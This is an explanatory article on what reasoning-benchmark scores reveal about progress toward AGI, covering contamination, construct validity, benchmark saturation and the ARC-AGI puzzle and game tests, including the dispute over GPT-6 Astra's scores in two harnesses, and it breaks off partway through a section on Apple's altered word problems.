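# From reasoning benchmarks to general reasoning: what test scores say about the path to artificial general intelligence

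## What a reasoning benchmark measures, and what counts as general

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Reasoning benchmarks consist of mathematics problems, logic puzzles, programming exercises and other questions that should require a system to draw conclusions. Most systems tested today are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next and write their answers by predicting one fragment at a time. Over the past few years, their scores on many of these tests have risen from poor to near-perfect. Some people take this as evidence that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across a very wide range of tasks, is close. Others think the scores mostly show that the models have become good at benchmarks.

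People who argue from scores to AGI rarely spell the argument out. It has three steps, and each can fail for its own reasons.

1. A high score shows skill at the test's tasks. This fails if the model met the questions during training, or if software around the model did part of the work.
2. Skill at the test's tasks shows general reasoning, meaning the ability to draw correct conclusions across unfamiliar kinds of problem. This fails if developers tuned the model to that style of question, or if the test's authors picked a narrow slice of the problems they could have asked.
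3. General reasoning leads to AGI. This fails if AGI also takes abilities that no test covers, and much depends on what one means by AGI.

### How current models work out an answer

Take a small problem. A teacher buys 7 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 3 pencils to each of 25 pupils. How many are left? (The answer is 9.)

A language model can reply with a number straight away, but it does better if it first writes out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, such as 7 × 12 = 84, then 25 × 3 = 75, then 84 − 75 = 9. Each line becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next, so at the end it only has to subtract two numbers it has already written. These lines may not show how the model actually reached its answer. In *Line Goes Up?*, a critique of benchmarks, Fodor (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers inserted a mistake near the start of the chain. On seven of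 eight tasks, the models still gave the same final answer more than 60% of the time.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* trains a model to write chains that reach the correct answer more often. The model attempts the pencil problem many times, a short program compares each final number with 9, and training makes whatever led to 9 more likely. Nobody has to read the steps, so the method is easy to repeat. It suits mathematics and programming best, because a program can check the answers there. Because the program checks only the final number, a chain with two errors that cancel out still receives the full reward.

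*Test-time compute* is the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to during training. On the pencil problem, a model might use it to write a longer chain that checks the subtraction, or to make twenty separate attempts and take the most common answer. The same model can therefore get different scores depending on how much test-time compute its users allow.

Then there is the *harness*, the software around the model during a test, which decides what the model sees, remembers and can do. If the harness supplies a calculator, the pencil problem tests whether the model can set up the sums. Without one, the model also has to multiply. If the harness erases the model's notes between steps, the model has to work out the 84 again. The difference can be large: in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis by the non-profit behind a well-known series of puzzles, the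 same model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. (Extra test-time compute does not always help, either. In the plainer harness the model did worse on its "low" reasoning setting than with reasoning set to "none".)

### Contamination

A model may also score well because its training data contains the test problems or close copies of them, which is called contamination. Developers try to filter these out, mostly by searching for stretches of text that the training data and the test share. Such a filter would catch a word-for-word copy of the pencil problem, but it would probably miss a problem about a farmer who fills 7 crates with 12 melons each and sells 3 melons to each of 25 customers, even though anyone who had learned to solve the melon problem could solve the pencil problem.

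Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for reworded copies of benchmark problems, which they call semantic duplicates. They searched a 1% sample of the text from its first phase of training and everything from the later phases, used a numerical measure of similarity to find the closest matches, and had another language model judge whether each match was the same problem. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for about 76% of the problems they took from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. No published filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. They also found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, in one of the training sets, an error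 the Olmo team has since fixed.

Spiesberger and colleagues also trained Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning over stories, to test how duplicates affect scores. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the other half, whose copies were left out of the training. Accuracy on a related benchmark of detective puzzles stayed flat. They call this shallow generalization, and it is harder to detect than memorization. Because the model can answer new MuSR questions, the usual precaution of holding some questions back would not reveal that the improvement is limited to MuSR.

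There are two reasons for caution. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the detective puzzles, where guessing gives about 24%, so the model may have been too weak for any gain to show. And the most striking result, a rise of 10 to 11 points, came from artificial duplicates that made up only 4 in every 10,000 training items. The researchers estimate that real training data contains duplicates at this rate, but they had found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo's data. The experiment therefore measures how much contamination at a realistic rate can raise scores, but its effect on any published score remains unknown, particularly for the largest models, whose training data outsiders cannot search.

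### Construct validity

Even if the training data were clean, we would still need a reason to think that the test measures reasoning. Psychologists face the same problem with tests of personality and intelligence, and they use the term *construct validity* for how well a test measures what it is claimed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) uses the example of GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems like the one about the pencils. The phenomenon of interest is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is whether each answer matches exactly. The score therefore measures how often a model's short answers match the expected ones, but people who quote it usually want to make a claim about mathematical reasoning.

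*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics tests to illustrate two ways of checking whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, a model that does well on one should do well on the others (convergent validity), and the mathematics scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores for other abilities (discriminant validity). A test can still mislead if its questions are too narrow. AIME, an American school competition that AI developers use as a benchmark, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. As Bean and colleagues point out, a good AIME score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

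"Measuring What Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks" used 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity. Most defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and just 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Many of the benchmarks have therefore not been shown to measure what they claim to, though they may still do so.

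*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) collected results on 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used. It found some evidence of convergence, in that a model that improved on one benchmark generally improved on others of the same type. It also found that models had passed 80% accuracy on 27 of the 52, and that scores often fell again when a harder benchmark arrived. Deveci and Ataman suspect from this that the gains often belong to particular benchmarks more than to reasoning in general. That inference seems weak, because a harder benchmark could lower scores even if a model's general reasoning had improved. They themselves list difficulty as one possible explanation.

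A test may also require only knowledge, not reasoning. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, an overview of its benchmarks, uses a distinction from psychology between crystallized intelligence, which relies on accumulated knowledge and skills, and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar kinds of problems. Remembering from the multiplication table that 7 × 12 is 84 uses the first, while working out from three examples what an invented symbol does to a pair of numbers, then applying it to a fourth pair, uses the second. On this view, developers can give a system the skill that most tests require by training it on enough data. François Chollet, who designed the original ARC-AGI puzzles, therefore defined intelligence in 2019 as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. A score alone does not reveal that efficiency,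 because one student may have studied for a day and another for ten years to get the same mark.

### Fodor's case against reading scores as competence

Fodor, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, combined many of these worries into one argument in February 2025. He concluded that benchmark scores are "highly unsuitable as a metric for generalisable competence". Part of his case is Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. High scores bring developers papers, publicity and customers, so developers choose data, designs and training methods that raise scores, which they can do even if no test questions leak. Similarly, when people practise for IQ tests, their scores rise but become worse at predicting anything else.

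He also objects that benchmark designers tend to assume, without testing it, that a task requiring insight from a person requires it from a machine. Chess once looked like such a task. He cites an experiment with BERT, an early language model, that shows how far a score can mislead. Researchers trained BERT on program-generated logical deduction problems, and it reached nearly perfect accuracy on new problems from the same program. They then used a slightly different program to draw problems from the same space. No person would have noticed a difference between the two sets, but BERT's accuracy fell, close to chance on the harder problems, because it had learned statistical quirks of the first program.

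Most of this evidence comes from older models such as BERT, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Fodor acknowledged that models trained to write long chains of thought were too new for anyone to have evaluated them properly, but he argued from the little the companies had published that these models would have the same faults. He correctly noted that checking final answers does not check the steps that led to them. This doesn't establish what the models learned in practice, which only tests on newer models can settle.

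People also disagree about what "reasoning" should mean. If it means a process, such as building a model of the problem and operating on its parts, then right answers alone can't establish that a system reasons, and Fodor's objection to benchmarks is nearly unanswerable. If it means reliable success on unfamiliar kinds of problem, then a good enough range of such problems could in principle show whether a system reasons, and the process matters mainly as a clue to where the system will fail.

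### When a benchmark stops telling models apart

Tests under this sort of pressure stop distinguishing the best models from one another. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined how often this happens. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. The definition doesn't depend on matching human performance, because models can exceed the human score and still differ from one another.

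Their saturation index is based on R, the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the difference that chance alone would produce. The index is exp(−R²), which is 1 when the scores are identical and falls towards 0 as they spread out. If the best model scores 92% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 90%, the formula treats the test as having 20 questions, the square root of 400, so that a few huge benchmarks do not dominate the results. R is then about 0.22 and the index about 0.95. If the fifth-best model had scored 70%, the index would be about 0.03.

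Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which counts as high saturation, and 14 of those reached 0.9. These counts depend on the square root in the formula. If the formula uses all 400 questions instead, the 92-against-90 example drops from 0.95 to about 0.38, or from "very high" to "moderate". When Akhtar and colleagues tested this change, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category. The index also uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so a benchmark on which five models all scored about 40% would count as saturated even though none of them had mastered the task.

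The best predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and the size of its test set. Among benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years, a difference too small to be statistically significant on its own. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula for saturation includes the number of questions. Citation counts made no clear difference once the researchers adjusted for age, and neither did whether answers were multiple-choice or free-form. Keeping the test questions private did not seem to reduce saturation either, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, far too few to rule out an effect.

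### Two definitions of AGI

Even a perfect test of general reasoning would leave open the step from general reasoning to AGI, a term people often define differently. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts and people with a strong forecasting record, defines it as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

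A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. A model trained on vast records of every office job might draft contracts and audit accounts better than nine professionals in ten, at a low price, yet need a hundred thousand rounds to learn a newly invented card game that a child picks up in five. It would count as AGI under the forecasters' panel's definition but not under ARC Prize's. A system that learned everything from as little practice as a person needs, but cost fifty times a person's wage to run, would meet ARC Prize's definition and fail the panel's on price alone. ARC Prize objects to economic definitions for this reason. It considers automating valuable work a useful goal but a wrong measure of intelligence.

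The abilities that tests leave out matter under both definitions. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used complete real-world tasks, yet the forecasters' definition is almost entirely about such tasks. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations in life. The organisation said when it launched them that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

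Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend heavily on how it is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and researchers checked, cites a survey in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task came 69 years before the median date for the full automation of labour. Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement, however. According to the report, people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

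## The ARC-AGI puzzles: a test built to resist memorisation

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) introduced the first ARC puzzles along with the definition of intelligence that shaped their design. Chollet objected to comparing people and machines by their skill at particular tasks, such as board games, arguing that experimenters can "buy" as much skill as they like by building knowledge of a task into a program or giving it enough practice.

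His definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills therefore takes account of the range of tasks (scope), how much those tasks differ from anything the system has encountered (generalization difficulty), what the system knew at the start (priors) and how much practice it has had since (experience). *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word.

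A puzzle in the style of Chollet's, though easier than most, pairs black grids containing a few grey shapes with copies in which one shape is red. In the first example, the shapes have two, three and five cells, and the five-cell shape, which is also the furthest left, turns red. The rule could be "colour the biggest shape" or "colour the leftmost shape". In the second, the leftmost shape has only two cells and stays grey, while a tall shape of six cells turns red. That rules out position, but the rule could still be "colour the tallest shape". In the third, a block of two rows of three cells turns red, although the four-cell column beside it is taller. Of these rules, only "colour the biggest shape" fits all three examples. The test grid has shapes of three, four and seven cells, and the solver must produce the whole grid with the seven-cell shape in red. It gets two attempts, and a single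 wrong cell makes an attempt fail.

Solving this takes no schooling, only the ability to see that touching cells form one object and to count them. Psychologists find these abilities in very young children, and ARC Prize calls them core knowledge priors. The real puzzles rely on the same abilities but combine them in harder ways. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches, describes a puzzle in which red lines act as mirrors and the solver must draw light-blue diamonds symmetrically around them, with only two examples as a guide. Chollet designed 1,000 puzzles by hand, according to *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and kept some hidden for official scoring. Because each puzzle has its own rule, remembering the answers to other puzzles doesn't help, and two or three examples are far too few for the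 statistical learning that had worked elsewhere in AI.

### Program search and test-time training

In 2020 Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, ran the first competition on the original puzzle set, now called ARC-AGI-1. It drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force *program search*, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the third version of the test.

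In program search, a programmer first writes a library of small operations, such as "find the largest shape", "turn it red" and "rotate the grid". The computer tries every short sequence of operations until one turns the first grid of each example into the second, then runs that sequence on the test grid. This method would solve the puzzle above with a two-step sequence. But a library of 100 operations allows 10,000 two-step sequences and 100 million four-step ones, so the search becomes impractical as rules get longer. Programmers also chose the operations with such puzzles in mind, so some of the skill came from their knowledge. This is one of Chollet's two ways to make a system more skilled without making it more intelligent.

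This style of solver dominated for the next three years. By early 2024 the best score was still only around 34%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold since 2020, but the extra text and computation barely helped with these grids.

The ARC Prize 2024 competition changed this. The best open-source entry reached 53.5% on the hidden puzzles with *test-time training* (another team scored 55.5% but kept its method to itself). Normally a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, stay fixed once training ends. Test-time training changes them again for each new puzzle, usually along these lines:

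1. Start with a model that has already practised on many grid puzzles but has never met this one.
2. Turn the new puzzle's examples into practice. If there are three, hide the output of one and let the other two serve as its examples. Doing this with each in turn gives three small puzzles whose answers the program already has.
3. Multiply them. Rotations and mirror images give eight versions of each, 24 in all, and swapping the colours turns those into hundreds. The rule survives these changes, since the biggest shape is still the biggest in a mirror.
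4. Train the model briefly on this collection, so that its weights shift towards the rule that all of these puzzles share.
5. Let the adjusted model solve the real test grid, often several times in different orientations, and choose the answer that comes up most. Then restore the old weights and start on the next puzzle.

The model learns the rule during the test, from the same few examples a person would see. This is much closer to what Chollet wanted to measure than using a library of operations. The model may not even need much prior training. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports that score on the public puzzles for a small network that started with random weights and trained only on ARC puzzles, with the test answers hidden.

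### Reasoning models and the second version

In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 made a breakthrough on ARC-AGI-1 without changing its weights. It worked out many of the rules by writing long chains of thought about each puzzle, at a cost of about $4,500 per puzzle. About a year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at under $12 per puzzle, a 390-fold reduction in cost, though Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of that to running fewer attempts in parallel.

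By then ARC Prize had a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, launched on 24 March 2025 (ARC Prize, 2025). It kept the grids but used longer rules, in which each step depends on the result of the last and a symbol's meaning may depend on what surrounds it. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the original set. At launch, language models that answered without a chain of thought scored 0%. The table shows later scores. The figure for o1-pro comes from eWeek and the others from Vahdati and colleagues, whose results run to February 2026.

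| System | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-pro (OpenAI) | – | – | 1% | $200 |
| Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | – | – | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) with Poetiq's refinement software | – | – | 54% | $30 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 90.5% | $11.64 | 54.2% | – |
| Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 93.0% | $1.88 | 68.8% | – |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (Google) | over 96% | $7.17 | 84.6% | $13.62 |

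Entries in the 2025 prize competition, which had to run on limited hardware, did far worse. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24% by combining test-time training with hundreds of thousands of artificial practice puzzles.

Vahdati and colleagues found that program search, neural networks and mixtures of the two all scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. They conclude that every approach shares a fundamental weakness at combining simple rules into longer ones. That is hard to square with the bottom row of the table, where the drop is from about 96% to 84.6%. Their answer is that the strongest models only close the gap by spending heavily. But people were not cheap either. The average test-taker solved about 60% of ARC-AGI-2, and eWeek gives the cost as $17 per puzzle, so by February 2026 the best model was both more accurate and slightly cheaper than the average person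 in the study. (The survey's figure of 100% for humans refers to panels, in which a puzzle counts as solved if enough of the members solve it.)

ARC Prize suspects that practice also contributed. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its prompt presented the grids as plain numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. The model still wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is the colour code ARC puzzles use. A developer could go much further than letting a model read existing puzzles. It could have the model invent new puzzles and solve them, check the solutions with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, almost every hidden puzzle would closely resemble one the model had practised, much as test problems resembled the reworded versions that Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's training data. In *ARC-AGI-3*,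 ARC Prize says it believes this happened to both versions, whether by accident or on purpose.

The colour code is weak evidence for that suspicion. ARC Prize had published hundreds of puzzles, and a model could have learned the code from web pages about them. Knowing that 3 means green also does little to help a model solve a hidden puzzle. The suspicion may still be right, but nobody outside the companies can tell how many points the practice added.

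Chollet and his colleagues at ARC Prize think o1 and o3 showed the first signs of fluid intelligence in this kind of AI, and that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark that showed precisely when this happened. But they argue that the models can reason only in fields their training data covered well, and only where a program can check the answers during training. Human reasoning, they say, isn't limited by knowledge in this way. They seem to overstate the difference, since people also reason better about subjects they know, but their view explains why they built the next version of the test around games that nobody had seen before.

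### Games without instructions

ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. It has 135 small games, called environments, instead of puzzles with examples. Of these, 25 are public demonstrations, 55 are semi-private, for testing commercial models, and 55 are fully private, for the prize competition. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

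A hypothetical game contains a small blue square, some walls, a yellow tile, and a crooked shape in the corner that resembles a mark on a door. Playing it would require all four abilities that ARC Prize says its games test.

- *Exploration* is pressing keys to discover that the blue square moves, and walking onto the yellow tile to see what happens.
- *Modelling* is working out that each visit to the tile turns the crooked shape by a quarter.
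- *Goal-setting* is guessing that the door will open once the shape matches the mark on it.
- *Planning and execution* is finding a short route that visits the tile the right number of times and then reaches the door, and changing the route if something unexpected blocks it.

Later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The designers also tried to prevent players from winning through luck or familiarity. They aimed to keep the chance of beating a level by random play below 1 in 10,000, though random play may occasionally beat an easy first level. To test a game's novelty, they checked whether one program could solve both it and another game while being at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

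Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. When ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of the environments, it means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person solves them all.

### Scoring by squared efficiency

ARC-AGI-1 and 2 counted only correct answers, but ARC-AGI-3 also counts actions. If a human needs *h* actions to complete a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI scores (*h* ÷ *a*)² for that level. When the human needs 10 actions, an AI that also needs 10 scores 100%, one that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Without the square, the last two would score 50% and 10%, which ARC Prize considered too generous to systems that try everything until something works. That approach had won a preview contest in 2025 with a score of 12.58%.

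Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15 for the last. An AI that matches the human on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. If it needed twice as many actions as the human on each of those three, it would score 10%.

ARC Prize's paper gives the 1% example, but in an official test the AI would probably score nothing. To save money, the testers stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, which would be about 50 here. The cutoff barely affects scores, because even an AI that finished on its fiftieth action would get only 4% for the level.

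The April 2026 revision of the paper still squares the ratio but changes which human player it uses for comparison. At launch, this was the second-best of the ten first-time players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explained. In the revision, it is the upper-median player among those who completed the level, for example the third-best of five, which is generally a slightly easier standard. The revision also gives limited extra credit for beating that player. The printed formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a level score of 132%, but the text gives the maximum as 115%. A separate cap keeps any game's score from exceeding 100%. The best score at release was 0.37% under the original rules, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and 0.50% in the revision, by Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

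Two features of this scoring affect comparisons with people. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time, or simulate thousands of moves in its reasoning, without lowering its score. ARC Prize does publish the dollar cost of each run. The human standard is also fairly demanding. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48%.

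### Why the official test allowed so little help

Opus 4.6 could score well above 0.50% with the right software around it. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University wrote a harness that let a model run Python code to search its record of past moves. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

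This result shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and send moves well enough to play TR87, so its 0% there was not a problem of perception or format. ARC Prize takes the result as proof that hand-built harnesses work on games their builders have seen and fail on others, and The Decoder likewise describes the 97.1% as the score on a "known" environment. But the paper names three games that the harness builders worked with, and TR87 isn't one of them. If the builders hadn't seen TR87, their harness carried over to at least one unfamiliar game, although it failed completely on BP35.

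A harness can also be pure cheating, as ARC Prize showed by releasing one that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. ARC Prize therefore excludes public games from its official results and originally ran every model with the same short prompt and no tools. In posts on X quoted by The Decoder, Chollet argued that a true AGI shouldn't need task-specific guidance when ordinary people manage without any.

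Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims that its harness raised Anthropic's Opus 5 from an official score of 30.16% to 99.95%. For the same reason, this self-reported figure means little unless the games were new to the people who built the harness.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

Scores rose quickly after the launch. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% by July, and Opus 5 scored 30.16%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra's scores on the semi-private games were 62.7% in what ARC Prize now calls the Standard harness and 99.9% in what it calls the Provider Adapter harness.

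The dispute over these two numbers began on 29 July with OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI's models do much of their reasoning in hidden messages before they reply. The official harness discarded these messages after every move. It also deleted the oldest parts of the conversation once it passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the limit allows only about 42 grids, which a long game soon exceeds.

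Suppose that on move 15 of the imagined game, a model works out in its hidden reasoning that the yellow tile turns the crooked shape. The Standard harness carries over only the notes in the model's visible reply, so the model can use this finding on move 16 only if it wrote it there. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the hidden reasoning between moves. When the conversation gets too long, this harness replaces the old parts with a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

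OpenAI found that these two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output. It obviously stood to gain from a higher score, but ARC Prize evidently took the complaint seriously, because it now reports results from both harnesses. Astra's look like this, with the cost of each whole test rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
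|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

In the Standard harness, higher reasoning effort lowered the cost of the test, because the model finished the games in fewer moves. In the Provider Adapter harness, the effort setting made little difference. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 96.7% there even with reasoning set to "none". That is 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The gap is a little puzzling, because with reasoning switched off there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve. The summaries of older moves, or some other difference between the two set-ups, must account for much of it.

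### Which score answers the question

The main argument for using the 62.7% score is fairness. The Standard harness runs every company's model in the same way, so Astra's 62.7% can be compared with Sol's 7.8%. News reports often compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% instead. The Next Web, which had done so itself, rightly objects that these scores come from different tests. Arguably, knowing what to write down is also part of learning a new game. A person who solved each level but took useless notes would also do badly after a night's sleep. The notes are also visible, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can read the hidden reasoning that the adapter carries from move to move.

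The argument for the 99.9% score is that the Standard harness puts the model at a disadvantage no human tester had, since people remember on move 16 what they were thinking on move 15. Unlike the harnesses ARC Prize had wanted to exclude, the adapter gives the model no hints about the games. The same two features also operate whenever someone uses ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. ARC Prize itself had predicted in March that the most general ideas from harnesses would end up inside the companies' own products. It cited chain of thought as a precedent, which began as a trick for prompting GPT-3 and later became part of how OpenAI's models work.

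The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies or years. But ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure whether an AI system can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person, and the Provider Adapter score seems better for that because it measures the system people actually use. The Next Web's headline also overstates the harness's contribution. OpenAI had already given GPT-5.6 Sol the same two features in July, and it scored 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the ones Astra played. Most of the improvement from 38.3% to 99.9% must therefore come from the model.

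The larger uncertainty is how much Astra practised on similar games, which only OpenAI knows. ARC Prize wants to discount systems that have trained on large numbers of imitation ARC-AGI-3 games, and it made the private games unlike the public ones so that such training would help less. But 25 public games had been available for more than five months when Astra came out, and developers had every reason to make more like them. If OpenAI trained Astra on thousands of small grid games, the 99.9% score is still impressive, but it is weaker evidence of how Astra would cope with unfamiliar tasks.

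### How Astra took notes

ARC Prize also examined the notes Astra wrote while it played. The model summarized each game as a small set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for recording the current position and planning moves. A made-up example for the imagined game is "Y: shape +90; door opens iff shape = mark; now 180 off, so Y twice, then door". ARC Prize describes these notes as compact symbolic world models. A world model is a representation that predicts how an environment will respond to actions.

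A shorthand like this takes up a few dozen characters instead of the 4,096 cells of a full grid, so it remains when older moves disappear, and the model can plan from it without rereading the whole history. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which would be difficult without some accurate way of predicting each action's effect.

Fodor's warning that a written chain of thought may not show how a model reached its answer also applies here, but with less force. In the Standard harness, the model loses its hidden reasoning after each move, so it must either write down what it has learned about the rules or work it out again from the record of play. The model therefore probably relies on its notes. However, the notes don't reveal how it found the rules, and a shorthand for a game with fixed rules may be of little use where the rules are vague or keep changing.

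### What ARC Prize makes of it

In the spring, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in ARC-AGI-3 scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize stood by this view when scores improved. In its September analysis, which Chollet reviewed before publication, it says that Astra "clears this bar" and is a noticeable step up in what the leading models can do. It declines to call Astra AGI, however, because the games are much tidier than real life.

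ARC Prize openly changes the test when systems do well on it, which a sceptic could call moving the goalposts. It says the series measures the remaining gap between AI and people, and that gap changes as AI improves. On that view, beating a version shows that one particular gap has closed, and even a perfect score could show at most that ARC Prize had not yet found another. The low scores of March were therefore never strong evidence that AGI was far away. They showed that models could not yet play these games under those conditions, and that changed within half a year.

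Another objection concerns the test's definition of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, warns that a definition tied so closely to one kind of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle. The three versions of ARC-AGI don't entirely remove this worry, because all of them use coloured grids and the same core knowledge. Still, the step from static puzzles to games without instructions was a large one, and models that had learned only a knack for the earlier puzzles would be unlikely to get so far with the games.

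The results also depend heavily on the system tested. Entrants in the 2026 prize competition have to run their systems without internet access and within nine hours, which excludes models like Astra that run on their makers' own computers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a November paper on one competition system, reports an official score of 16.53 on the fully private games. Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% aren't strictly comparable because they came from the semi-private games. Still, the gap suggests that systems on modest hardware fall far short of what the largest models can do. The paper's subtitle also attributes the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 to perception, not planning, whereas ARC Prize had concluded from the Duke experiment that perception was not what held the leading models back. Both could be right, since the systems differ so much in size.

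For its next benchmarks, ARC Prize is considering how to test recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own abilities, and open-ended innovation. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger), a paper on a small ARC solver, already describes ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation. Such a test will be hard to build because a new idea has no correct answer to check it against, and two competent judges may disagree about whether it is good. In every version so far, a program could check whether the solver had produced the right grid or reached the end of a level, and the designers could measure beforehand how well people did.

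## Changing the details of problems that models can solve

The designers of ARC-AGI kept inventing new puzzles so that memory would not help. An easier approach is to take a problem that a model already solves and change details that should not make it harder. Anyone who can work out how many pencils a teacher with 7 boxes has left should do just as well if the teacher becomes a farmer, the 7 boxes become 9, or four of the pencils are blue. A model that does worse after such changes was probably relying on something other than the method, such as a copy of the original problem in its training data.

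### Apple's altered word problems

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., Apple, October 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, into templates and used a program to fill in new names and numbers, making 50 versions of each question. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The strongest models' scores barely fell, though. GPT-4o's average dropped by 0.3 points, which means little when each of the 100 original questions is worth a full point.

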